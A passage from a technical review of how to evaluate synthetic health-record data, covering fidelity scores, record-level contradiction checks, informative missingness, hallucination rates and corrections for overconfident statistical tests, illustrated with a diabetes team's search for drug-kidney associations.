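In the real data, half of the patients on the drug come to harm, as do half of those not on it. Harm is also equally common in carriers and non-carriers of the variant. Every two-variable table has 25% of patients in each cell, in both datasets. But a doctor with the real data could prevent all harm by giving the drug only to carriers, while in the synthetic data neither the drug nor the variant appears to matter.

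With very large samples, the scores would be as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Total variation score, each variable | 1.00 |
| Correlation and contingency scores, each pair | 1.00 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance (0 is perfect) | about 0.10 |
| Real-versus-synthetic score, logistic regression | 1.00 |
| Real-versus-synthetic score, a model that learns combinations | 0.50 |
| Gap in AUROC for predicting harm, logistic regression | 0 |
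| Gap in AUROC for predicting harm, a model that learns combinations | 0.50 |

Ordinary logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so it cannot represent "exactly one of the two" unless the analyst includes interaction terms. This limitation matters for one of SDV's real-versus-synthetic scores, which uses logistic regression. The Wasserstein distance reflects the difference here, but it would fall below 0.001 if the table had 80 more columns of the same kind, all independent and perfectly reproduced.

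Real generators can fail in this way. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that try to recover real people's data from synthetic tables, describes the generator PrivSyn. It draws each column independently, then edits the records until the counts for pairs of variables match. *SoK* conjectures that PrivSyn's records lack agreement among three or more columns, and notes that the study's own fidelity scores would not reveal this.

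One remedy is to compare larger tables. In the example above, the three-way table has a total variation score of 0.50. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a fidelity measure that averages total variation distance over tables of one to five variables. However, 80 conditions form 82,160 trios, and the average can hide a lost interaction just as it hides a lost correlation. A more useful approach is for the team to name the interactions it cares about, such as drug, sex and kidney failure, and ask the data holder to compare those tables directly.

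### Nearly a million patients in Andalusia

*High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test for the diabetes team. The study used the records of 908,673 adults diagnosed with diabetes in southern Spain between 2003 and 2022. Each record contained the patient's sex and a sequence of diagnoses with the patient's age at each one, but no prescriptions or laboratory results.

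Ortuño and colleagues used 80% of the patients to train a generator that combines an autoencoder with adversarial training, and kept the other 20% for testing. To separate two sources of variation, they first made five replicas from the same 80%, changing only the random starting point. They then divided the patients afresh five times and made one replica from each division. Every run produced 800,000 synthetic patients, and cleaning removed about 12% of them. Nearly 8% of the generator's patients had no diabetes diagnosis, although it was trained only on people with diabetes.

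After cleaning, the five replicas from a single division had these scores:

| Score | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contingency | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| How often one condition follows another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The medians were mostly above 0.95, and replicas from different divisions gave similar results. Models that predicted chronic kidney disease had an AUROC of about 0.70 when trained on synthetic patients and 0.73 when trained on real ones. Adding synthetic patients to the real ones did not improve the predictions.

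The researchers then checked a clinical pattern, women's rate of new diagnoses minus men's in each five-year age band. In the real data, women have slightly more diagnoses in early adulthood, men have more between about 45 and 65, and women have more again in later life. The researchers compared this curve with the replicas' curves using dynamic time warping, which lines up two curves even if the same pattern appears at later ages in one of them, then adds up the remaining differences. Curves from different divisions of the real data were about 0.01 apart. The replicas' curves were 0.25 to 0.64 away from the real curve, so even the closest was about 25 times as far from it as the real curves were from each other.

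| Replica | Contingency score | Distance from the real curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.961 (lowest of the five) | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.971 (highest of the five) | 0.64 |

The contingency score did not help in choosing between the replicas. The replica with the best score did worst on the clinical check, with a curve that fluctuated implausibly, and the one with the lowest score did almost as badly. Ortuño and colleagues suggest that high statistical scores may even compete with clinical accuracy, but five replicas are too few to show that. The distance measure can also mislead because it tolerates delays, which makes it a poor guide to the age at which men overtake women. Replica 3 had the second-best distance, 0.30, yet the researchers single it out for a divergent or delayed pattern.

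Across all conditions, the correlation between real and synthetic prevalence was 0.989, but the typical relative error (root mean square) was 65%. A few very common conditions can produce a high correlation even if the synthetic prevalence of rare ones is badly wrong. Relative errors rose substantially for conditions with a prevalence below 5%, and excluding those conditions lowered the typical error to 46%.

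In this cohort, 5% of the training patients is about 36,000 people, so the generator made large errors even on conditions with thousands of examples. The researchers attribute this to its bias toward frequent patterns. They had also trained it with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the output can reveal about any one person, and this may have contributed to the errors. Since the threshold comes from one generator and one dataset, the diabetes team cannot assume that a condition affecting 6% of its patients is safe.

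The correlation scores of zero came from pairs of rare conditions, mainly because the synthetic correlation had the opposite sign to the real one. Under SDV's formula, a score of zero means that a perfect correlation in the real data was exactly reversed in the synthetic data. This can easily happen when only two patients have both conditions, because any two points lie on a straight line. Some of these reversals may therefore be noise in both datasets, but a search for associations would still find them and could make a risk factor look protective.

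### What good prediction is evidence for

Ortuño and colleagues argue that their data are still useful. They cite a suggested rule that synthetic data are good enough if predictive performance falls by no more than 5%, and theirs fell by about 4%. The rule is lenient because it measures the fall as a share of the whole AUROC, although 0.5 is chance. The model lost 0.03 of the 0.23 above chance, or 13%. Even so, a model trained only on synthetic data ranked real patients nearly as well as one trained on hundreds of thousands of real patients. This would not have been possible if the generator had lost the main predictors of kidney disease.

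The models trained on real and synthetic data also ranked the predictors fairly similarly by importance. The researchers compared the rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The score was about 0.71 to 0.75 between models trained on real data and those trained on synthetic data, compared with more than 0.9 between models trained on different parts of the same dataset.

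This is good evidence for using the data to develop and compare prediction models for a common outcome, provided that someone tests the final model on real patients. It also supports using the data to shortlist common conditions that may predict kidney disease. It is weaker evidence about any particular association, because a predictor's importance usually doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the risk. The diabetes team wants to know whether a generator preserves associations between drugs and kidney failure, but the study offers no evidence on this because its records had no prescriptions.

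A small pilot outside medicine suggests that quality scores can be poor predictors of which findings will hold up. *What Fidelity Metrics Miss* (Inoue and Yasutake, 2026) describes a Japanese platform where researchers explore synthetic records of pupils' study habits and then have their findings checked on the real records. Across 25 requests from four researchers, an average of 36% of findings held up, and the rate varied widely between datasets with similar fidelity scores. Those scores compared only summary statistics for each variable, so the pilot is weak evidence about the stronger tests above. Some sets of scores also differ from clinicians' judgements of the same data.

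### What to request with a score

A score is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a copy of the source data with each column shuffled separately, and the ceiling is the score that one random half of the source data gets against the other half. Goncalves and colleagues measured the pairwise correlation difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each real correlation and its synthetic counterpart, so lower is better. On eight variables from breast cancer records, the best generator scored 0.02. One adversarial network scored 0.76, so it preserved the correlations no better than the floor, a generator that treated the columns as independent and scored 0.73.

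Fixed labels, such as "excellent" for scores above 0.90, cannot replace this comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that the same damage, such as deleting 10% of values at random, changed the scores by different amounts in their two datasets. They recommend comparing scores only within the same dataset.

The team should also ask for several replicas. *One Table, Many Queries* reports that some scores are much less repeatable than others. Depending on the score, agreement between runs on how to rank the generators ranged from 0.59 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Ortuño and colleagues recommend making several replicas and discarding those that fail clinical checks. This is a sensible way to remove bad data, but a replica that passes one check may fail another, and a team that receives only the selected replica cannot tell how much the others differed.

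With five replicas, the diabetes team could run its search in each and drop any association that appears in only one or two. An association that appears in all five could still be an error that the generator makes every time. For example, the Andalusian synthetic data consistently overrepresented women.

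## Finding contradictions inside individual records

The diabetes team can look for impossible patients on its own, because it already has the synthetic records and a rule such as "no blood tests after death" needs no real data for comparison. The quality scores can't replace this check, because a few hundred impossible records among 100,000 barely change an average.

### Six kinds of contradiction

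In this table, filtration means the laboratory's estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. It is around 100 in a healthy young adult, and a value that stays below 15 means kidney failure.

| Contradiction | Example | Rule to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with age or sex | A man has pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy | No pregnancy diagnoses in men |
| Treatment without a reason, or despite a known danger | A patient with a filtration of 20 starts metformin, a diabetes drug whose American label rules it out below 30 | No first metformin prescription within 90 days after a filtration below 30 |
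| Laboratory values that cannot coexist | A filtration of 12 appears beside a normal creatinine, the blood result from which laboratories calculate it | Filtration recalculated from creatinine, age and sex is close to the recorded value |
| Events in an impossible order | Dialysis starts two years before the first sign of kidney disease | No dialysis before an abnormal kidney result or diagnosis |
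| Care with no consequences | Filtration halves in a year, and nobody repeats the test or changes a prescription | A new test, referral or prescription follows within 90 days |
| Missing values that carry no meaning | Patients with failing kidneys have no more kidney tests than anyone else | Tests become more frequent as filtration falls |

The first four kinds overlap with the rules Patient-Zero applies to its own output. Lai and colleagues require, for example, that ovarian conditions occur only in patients with ovaries, and that a response to treatment comes after the treatment. They list no rules for the last two kinds, which are harder to judge from one record.

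Few of these rules are absolute. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug against the advice on its label, and transgender men can become pregnant. Dialysis may come first in a hospital's records because the patient received earlier care elsewhere. A rule with exceptions is still useful if the team knows how often they occur in real records.

Rules about which diagnoses occur in only one sex can come from the source data instead of a textbook. The tutorial *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* takes the three most common diagnoses that occur in only one sex in the real data, then measures how often they appear in the other sex in the synthetic data. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar test on records from two American medical centres, comparing five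 adversarial networks with a simple method that drew each variable independently. The simple method matched the prevalence of individual variables best at both centres, but on sex-specific diagnoses it was the worst method at one centre and one of the two worst at the other.

Laboratory values offer the most exact checks, because some of them are calculated from others. For example, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL should have an estimated kidney filtration rate of about 86 mL/min/1.73 m² under the 2021 formula that American kidney specialists recommend. Laboratories have changed formulas over the years, so a check should accept a result that matches any formula in use at the time. Records can also be checked where two sources measure the same thing. *ESL-Bench* (2026), a set of synthetic health histories, includes a check that wearable-device readings agree with clinic examinations.

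Too few flagged values can also indicate a problem with a generator. *EHR2Path* (2025) describes a model that predicts how a patient's hospital record will continue. Its automated checks flag any value outside the middle 98% of real values, and any jump between consecutive measurements larger than 99% of real jumps. Another check, for consistent blood pressures, found no violations. The paper describes the rates of out-of-range values, 0.23% to 1.69%, as low. But about 2% of real values fall outside the middle 98% by definition, so a much lower rate may mean that a generator produces too few extreme values. This matters to the diabetes team because the patients they are looking for, whose kidney function declines unusually fast, have extreme values.

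Care that has no effect on the patient is easiest to detect by counting how often it occurs. One patient's blood pressure may stay high despite treatment, but in the older version of Synthea this happened to every patient with hypertension. Clinical notes can have a related weakness. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) reports that its German notes resembled real ones most closely in structure and timing, and less closely in whether the patient's care made sense from one step to the next.

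### When a missing test is information

As in the asthma study, a missing result can be evidence about the patient, because doctors often order a test when they suspect a problem. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also warns that doctors test more often as disease becomes more severe.

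Statisticians call missingness informative when the chance that a value is missing depends on the patient's condition. Filling every gap destroys this information, but a generator can also leave the right number of gaps and scatter them at random, as in these invented figures:

| Filtration | Share of patients | Kidney tests a year, real | Kidney tests a year, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | 80% | 1 | 2 |
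| 30 to 60 | 15% | 4 | 2 |
| Below 30 | 5% | 12 | 2 |
| All patients | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The overall rate matches the real records exactly, but the synthetic records don't reproduce the link between testing and illness. Someone searching them for patients who decline quickly would have two measurements a year instead of the twelve in the real records.

Existing scores often miss this. According to Zhu and colleagues, most tools compare no more than the share of missing values in each variable. When they deleted values in a pattern that depended on another variable or on the value itself, their own score for links between missing values was poor at detecting the pattern. The diabetes team would do better to ask the hospital group for the real-data column of the table above.

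Some researchers now train generators to reproduce the gaps. Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series*, trained a diffusion model on 13 common blood tests from 8,267 hospital admissions. They divided each week into four-hour steps, and for every step the model generated a value and a marker for whether anyone had measured it. Values were present in 21% of the real data and 26% of the synthetic data, so the synthetic patients had about a quarter more test results. Giving the model the time since each test was last done brought the values slightly closer to the real ones but increased the excess of tests. When the researchers plotted values and gaps together, real and synthetic patients overlapped substantially. They did not report whether sicker synthetic patients had more tests.

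When a participant drops out of a clinical trial, every later visit in their record is blank. *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025) found only a few earlier studies that both generated health tables and handled missing values, and none discussed patterns of missingness like this one.

Simulated data can have too few gaps in some fields and too many in others. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, examined a benchmark for AI agents that look for overdue care. Staff had created the benchmark by putting Synthea patients through a demonstration record system. In a real comparison group, race was unknown for 65% of patients, language for 64% and gender for 12%. The benchmark had far fewer unknowns in these fields, but the evidence needed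 to judge whether a patient's care was up to date was missing 79% of the time, compared with 67% in the real group.

The benchmark's existing checks, which score the agents' output, did not detect these problems. The original benchmark passed every check, scoring at least 0.925 where 0.90 was required. A version that the researchers had deliberately made unrealistic by filling in rows wholesale also passed every check, with a lowest score of 0.917.

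Bazgir and colleagues then tried to make the benchmark more realistic by replacing some gaps with invented results and dates. This cut the share of patients with no usable rows from 39% to 3%. They count that as an improvement, but the share among real patients was 30%, and by their own measure the benchmark's average distance from the real group tripled. Filling gaps also seems to have created new contradictions. In one of their examples, a patient has an HbA1c result dated 11 March 2026, but the record lists the testing requirement as last met on 11 March 2025. The software then suggests scheduling an HbA1c test. A simple rule comparing the two dates would have caught this.

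Better simulators can have the same gap. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) acknowledges that its benchmark, whose realism doctors have assessed, does not explicitly simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors. Software that works well on its records may therefore fail on real records that have these problems.

### Turning rules into automated tests

*A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues, 2025) describes Medical Data Pecking, a method that applies two ideas from software testing to health data. The first is unit tests, which are small programs that each check one part of a larger program. The second is coverage, the share of the code that those tests run.

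The user specifies a disease, a region and a coding system, and describes the database. A language model searches for published figures, finds the matching codes and writes each test as a short Python function. It then checks the figures with a new search. The tests run inside the hospital's own system, so the language model never receives patient records.

One published test calculates the percentage of patients with type 2 diabetes who also have a fatty liver diagnosis, and passes if that percentage is between 55% and 70%. Where the literature gives a single figure, a test passes if the observed rate is within 15% of it.

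These tests examine a whole group of patients, so they would not find a pregnant man. Girshovitz and colleagues leave such fixed rules to older tools, although they suggest that their framework could also test doses and the order of events. The same format works well for contradictions inside records. Each test needs to count the records to which the rule applies and the records that break it. For the diabetes team, the output might look like this (the figures are invented):

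| Test | Synthetic records it applies to | Synthetic records that fail | Source records that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test after death | 9,000 | 0% | 0% | Pass |
| Pregnancy diagnosis in a man | 52,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% | Fail |
| Metformin started with filtration below 30 | 4,000 | 5% | 1% | Fail |
| Dialysis before any sign of kidney disease | 1,500 | 12% | 11% | Pass |
| Dose above the recommended maximum | 0 | – | – | Not tested |

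The synthetic data pass the dialysis test because their records break the rule about as often as the real ones do. Failing every record that broke it would have penalised the generator for copying a real feature of hospital data. The team cannot fill in the fourth column itself, but the hospital group can run the same tests on the source data and return only the percentages.

Because the synthetic records contain no doses, none of them broke the rule in the last row, and software that reports only passes and failures might count this as a pass. Girshovitz and colleagues use a third result, "no reference", for tests that lack a published figure to compare with, and they map which fields no test has covered. The team should do the same and pay most attention to the fields its question depends on, since even many tests of demographic fields don't check prescriptions.

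Tests can also be wrong. Girshovitz and colleagues used their method to run 55 to 73 tests on each of four groups of patients, and at least 90% of the tests failed in every group. A reviewer judged only 43% to 61% of the reference figures accurate. One drug test in their published diabetes report passed although the expected figure was 48.6% and the observed figure was 0%.

Some failed tests exposed genuine problems in the data. In one set of real intensive-care records, the tests found almost no heart failure because the diagnosis codes lacked their decimal points. An ordinary search for patients with heart failure would have missed them too.

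SyntheticMass, a public collection of Synthea records, failed 71 of the 73 tests. The tests found no heart failure, stroke or depression among people with hypertension, which the researchers attribute to gaps in how Synthea models related diseases. The tests also found nobody taking common blood pressure drugs such as lisinopril, but this may be an error in the tests, which often looked for more specific drug codes than the datasets used. A rate of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check the codes before concluding that the generator is flawed.

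### What rules miss

Records can pass plausibility rules and still be useless for discovery. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, used 1,200 invented cases with independently sampled characteristics, so no characteristic had a built-in association with another. Yet only 12 cases (1%) broke either of two plausibility rules. One rule flagged people with diseased arteries but no risk factors. The other flagged people under 40 with diseased arteries or at least three risk factors.

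Rules are also poor at detecting wrong proportions. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared the sex ratios of synthetic patients with real figures for 20 diseases. Five of the seven models it tested, all now old, got the ratio wrong for 17 or 18 diseases. They all got it right for pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, the two diseases that a rule about impossible sexes would check.

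The synthetic mental-health notes in *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) contain errors, only some of which rules could catch. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, wrote four kinds of document for each of 12,960 invented patients. One of the researchers, a professor of mental health nursing, then assessed a sample of 192 documents.

He found most of the patients' stories realistic, but many details were wrong, particularly in Llama's documents. Doses varied at random and tended to be high. The models sometimes recommended valproate for a woman of child-bearing age, which doctors generally avoid because the drug can harm a fetus. Llama repeatedly suggested quetiapine, an antipsychotic, where it was unsuitable, such as for sleep. A program could check for all of these once it had extracted the drugs, doses and reasons from the text. Other passages were too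 vague to check. One stated that a diagnosis followed "laboratory tests" without naming them or giving results.

The most worrying error was a bias that only a count across patients could reveal, since a patient who uses marijuana breaks no rule. Sharoff and colleagues gave the models otherwise identical patients described as White British, Afro-Caribbean or first-generation Afro-Caribbean. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in the White British documents and 1,189 times in the two Afro-Caribbean sets, or about 24 times as often per set. For Mistral, the ratio was about 1.5. Anyone who searched Llama's documents for associations would have found a strong link between ethnicity and drug use that came entirely from the model.

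Deleting every record that breaks a rule removes only the visible errors. If a generator gives pregnancies to men, it has not properly learned how sex relates to diagnosis, and the remaining records may have subtler faults of the same kind. Deletion also changes the mix of patients. The team should therefore report how many records failed each test before any cleaning.

Strict rules are especially dangerous in discovery because they can delete the finding. Suppose a diabetes drug causes kidney failure in patients whose kidneys were healthy. A rule that kidney failure must follow years of declining filtration would remove those patients. Rules should delete only records that are impossible, such as those with a blood test after death, and surprising records should go to a clinician.

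### Why nearly every record can be a "hallucination"

In the largest study of false records, *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) treated each of 12 real health datasets, with between about 31,000 and 4 million people in each, as a complete population. They made 6,354 versions of these populations by including different columns. They then trained seven generators on 10,000 records from each version and produced ten synthetic datasets from each trained generator.

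The researchers counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if nobody in that version of the population had exactly the same combination of values, after grouping numbers into bands. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%. For most generators, though, the rate had no detectable effect on how well models trained on the synthetic data predicted outcomes in real patients. The largest effect was a drop in AUROC of 0.0002 per percentage point, so going from no hallucinations to 100% would lower AUROC by only 0.02.

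The high rate is mostly due to the number of possible combinations of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. If all were equally likely, a population of one million would include less than 0.1% of them. A new, real patient would then have a 99.9% chance of matching nobody and therefore being counted as a hallucination. Matches are more common in practice because real variables are correlated and many are rarely "yes", but health records can also have hundreds of variables. Consistent with this, Pilgram and colleagues found more hallucinations in datasets with more columns and categories.

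The measure therefore counts plausible new patients together with impossible ones. If the population includes no man with breast cancer, a synthetic one counts as a hallucination, just as a woman with prostate cancer does. The researchers chose exact matching because it needs no medical rules, which would have required expert knowledge of all 12 datasets. But a rate of 99.1% could include almost no impossible patients or a great many.

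Pilgram and colleagues suggest that hallucinations did so little harm to prediction because the unusual combinations may mostly involve variables unrelated to the outcome, or categories too rare to affect many predictions. They were able to estimate the effect from only 20% of their trained generators, because the hallucination rate hardly varied in the other populations.

Decision-tree models trained on the synthetic data performed worse than those trained on real data. Their AUROC was typically more than 0.10 lower in 7 of the 12 populations, and 0.19 lower in the worst. The hallucination rate did not explain these losses.

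The study offers little reassurance for discovery, because an open-ended search may find something new in the rare categories and apparently irrelevant variables that a prediction model can ignore. Suppose 60 of the diabetes team's 100,000 synthetic patients take a rarely used drug, and 6 of them develop kidney failure, the same 10% rate as among everyone else. If the generator wrongly gives kidney failure to 6 more of the 60, all with normal filtration results, the rate among people on the drug doubles to 20%. Only 0.006% of the records would be wrong, too few to noticeably affect AUROC, but the team would have a false warning about the drug. A test that compared kidney failure diagnoses with filtration results would find all six errors.

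## Testing associations, effect sizes and p-values

Records that break no rule can still show a false association. Suppose the diabetes team searches its 100,000 synthetic records and finds more kidney failure among people on a certain drug, with a p-value of 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug and kidney failure were unrelated. The standard calculation is valid only if every row is a separate person from the population. These rows were generated from the records of only 10,000 people, so the p-value would be wrong even if the generator were perfect.

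### Why ordinary tests are overconfident

The simplest case is an average, such as mean age. Let n be the number of source records, m the number of synthetic records and σ² the variance of age among patients. The average in the source data differs by chance from the average in the population, with variance σ²/n. An ideal generator produces records that scatter around the source average, which adds a second chance error with variance σ²/m. The two errors are independent, so the variance of the synthetic average is about

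σ²(1/n + 1/m)

Ordinary software calculates the variance from the m rows alone, as σ²/m, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + m/n). This correction factor comes from *Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2014), which introduced variance estimates that work with a single synthetic dataset.

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the true standard error is larger, the interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time:

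| Synthetic records per source record | True standard error ÷ reported one | Intervals that contain the true value | True null hypotheses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 (the diabetes case) | 3.32 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 10.05 | 15% | 85% |

In the diabetes case, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 55% of the time. Generating more records raises this rate further, because σ²/m shrinks towards zero while σ²/n stays the same. The confidence interval narrows around the source average, which still contains chance error.

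One experiment's results closely match the second row. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, treated 45,222 American census records as a whole population. They drew samples of 5,000 from it and used Synthpop, a program that models one variable after another, to make 5,000 synthetic records from each sample. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for mean age contained the true value 83.5% of the time. Multiplying the standard errors by √2 raised this to 95%.

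### Searching thousands of associations

The same error does much more damage in a search. Suppose the team tests 1,000 pairs of drugs and outcomes, and none of them is truly related. With an ideal generator, the expected numbers of false findings are:

| Data | p below 0.05 | p below 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real records | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 synthetic records | 166 | 4 |
| 100,000 synthetic records | 555 | 221 |

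The last column shows the results after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. On real data, this keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but 221 false findings remain on the team's synthetic data because any correction for multiple testing relies on the p-values being correct.

The team can correct the p-values by dividing each test statistic by 3.32. To be significant at the 5% level, an association then needs a reported statistic of 6.5 instead of the usual 1.96. The software would print a p-value of about 8 in 100 billion for a statistic of 6.5. To remain significant after the Bonferroni correction as well, the association needs a reported statistic of about 13.5.

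Comparing replicas does not remove these false findings. If people on a drug had more kidney failure by chance in the source data, a good generator will copy that coincidence into every replica. Agreement among five replicas shows that the generator reproduces the pattern reliably, but the pattern may not exist outside those 10,000 people.

### When the generator is biased

Real generators also have bias, meaning that the value they reproduce differs systematically from the true one. For a fixed generator, the average squared error of a synthetic mean is

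σ²/m + bias²

and more records reduce only the first term. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) works through a case in which the true proportion is 45% but the generator produces 50%. A nominal 95% interval contains the true value 81.4% of the time with 100 generated answers, and only 10.9% of the time with 1,000.

Neural networks seem especially prone to such failures. When Decruyenaere and colleagues repeated the census experiment with CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, ordinary confidence intervals for mean age contained the true value 12% of the time. The √2 correction raised that to 13%. The estimates were less than 2% off on average, but they varied far more between runs than the formula allows for.

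Adding source data also helps these networks less than it should. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated patients whose deaths depended on age, disease stage and therapy, with source datasets of 50 to 5,000 people. That hundredfold increase should make an estimate ten times as precise. With CTGAN, the estimated average of a blood marker became only about five times as precise, and the estimated proportion of patients on therapy became only between two and three times as precise. The researchers' explanation is that a network trained to minimise one overall error cannot also minimise the error in every average, slope and odds ratio that someone might later calculate.

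A biased generator can also erase real effects. With 5,000 source records, CTGAN's data lost almost all of the effect of therapy on death and 98% of the effect of age. Synthpop's data reproduced both effects to within 3%, but Synthpop had an advantage because the researchers had given it the true diagram of which variables depend on which. A Bayesian network given the same diagram still lost more than half of each effect, which the researchers attribute to its sorting age into bands.

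In this experiment, the researchers tuned CTGAN to match each variable separately, which is also what many published scores measure. A generator like this would hide a drug's harm from the diabetes team, and no adjustment to the p-values would reveal it.

Kulynych and colleagues warned that mixing synthetic records with real ones can invalidate ordinary tests. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) states that mixing them can also introduce bias.

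### Correcting the standard error and combining replicas

The simplest remedy is to multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n), which requires knowing n. This works for conventional statistical generators that have the right form, but Decruyenaere and colleagues stress that it is a minimum correction. Even with Synthpop, it raised coverage from 70.5% to only 87% for the effect of age on income in the census data, a quantity that is harder to estimate.

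Another option is to limit m. If the hospital group released only 1,000 synthetic records, ordinary intervals would contain the true value 94% of the time. But they would be about 3.2 times as wide as intervals from the source data, so the team would miss many modest effects. With all 100,000 records and the correction, the intervals would be only 5% wider than those from the source data. A small release therefore makes sense mainly when the data holder expects users to ignore the correction.

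A third approach is to analyse several replicas separately and average the estimates. The variance of that average depends on how the data holder produced the replicas. In this table, M is the number of replicas, W is the average variance that ordinary software reports within a replica, and B is the variance of the estimates between replicas.

| Type of replica | Variance of the combined estimate |
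|---|---|
| All from one trained generator | W(m/n + 1/M) |
| Each from a fresh random draw of the generator's parameters | (1 + 1/M)B − W |
| Partly synthetic | W + B/M |

The second formula is the statistician Donald Rubin's original proposal, according to *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023). It works because the fresh draws represent the uncertainty in the generator's estimate of the population. The formula can give a negative number, in which case analysts use another estimate.

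Using the wrong row is an easy mistake with serious results. Ten files from one trained network differ only through the randomness of the final sampling, so B is about equal to W, and Rubin's formula reduces to W/M. For ten files of 10,000 records, that is σ²/100,000, the overconfident answer the rules are meant to prevent. The team must therefore ask whether the hospital group redrew the parameters for each replica.

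*An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) tested the first formula on a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish cancer registry. The team drew 1,000 samples of 903 to 2,625 people from each dataset and estimated one odds ratio by logistic regression. With a generator built from decision trees, results stopped improving at about ten replicas. At that point, bias was close to zero, and the chance of detecting the effect was close to the 80% that real samples of that size would give. Making every replica ten times larger added little, as the formula predicts.

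They recommend at least ten replicas, each the size of the source data. This is reasonable for an analysis like theirs, which estimates a single odds ratio chosen in advance. Their coverage figures need careful interpretation, though, because they measure how often an interval contained the average of all the estimates, even if that average was wrong. On two of the three datasets, CTGAN had high bias but coverage above 95%. They had more experience with tree-based generators than with CTGAN, and their version of CTGAN allowed only limited tuning.

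### Removing the bias for a known analysis

*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) shows how a data holder can correct synthetic data for an analysis it knows a user will run. To correct an average, the data holder generates a very large sample, perhaps a million records, and compares its mean with the source mean. If the synthetic patients are two years too old on average, the data holder subtracts two years from every synthetic age.

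The effect of a treatment takes more work. Let A be the treatment a synthetic patient received, E(A | X) the average treatment that the generator gives to patients with the same characteristics X, and b the correction that the treatment effect needs, which the data holder estimates from the source data. It then adds

b × (A − E(A | X))

to that patient's outcome. This moves the outcomes of treated and untreated patients apart, or closer together, by the amount needed. The user still multiplies the standard error by √(1 + m/n).

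The researchers tried the method on the International Stroke Trial, treating its 19,285 complete cases as the population. In this population, the risk of death by six months was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin. They repeatedly sampled 500 patients and generated 500 synthetic ones from each sample. In the 15 repetitions they plotted, seven intervals from the unadjusted synthetic data excluded the true difference, even with the larger standard error. After debiasing, all 15 intervals included it.

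Fifteen intervals are only an illustration, but the group's larger simulation gave broadly similar results. Debiasing brought coverage for an average close to 95% with both networks tested. For the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, it did so with an autoencoder but not with CTGAN. All of these examples had few variables.

The main obstacle to using debiasing for discovery is that someone must specify the analysis beforehand. It also needs the source data and the generator, so the diabetes team could not apply it alone. Decruyenaere and colleagues leave debiasing for several analyses at once to future work. Debiasing would suit a release meant for one agreed comparison, such as a teaching dataset based on a published trial.

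*GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) presents a later method that covers logistic regression, the usual model for outcomes such as kidney failure. In one of its simulations, with 200 real and 200 synthetic records, the standard error of a coefficient was 0.87 with real data, 1.41 with ordinary synthetic data and 0.87 with the new method.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a method that measures how far synthetic estimates were from real ones on past questions and uses those errors to calibrate the interval for a new question. Its tests on real data cover opinion surveys and the evaluation of AI systems. A hospital group could apply the method by comparing real and synthetic estimates for, say, fifty established drug effects. This assumes that the new association resembles the established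 ones, which is doubtful for a surprising finding about a rare drug.

### How privacy noise produces discoveries

Differential privacy adds another source of error. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any output. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, and some researchers regard a value of 1 or less as strong protection. Ordinary statistical tests do not account for this noise, so the noise can appear as a difference between groups.

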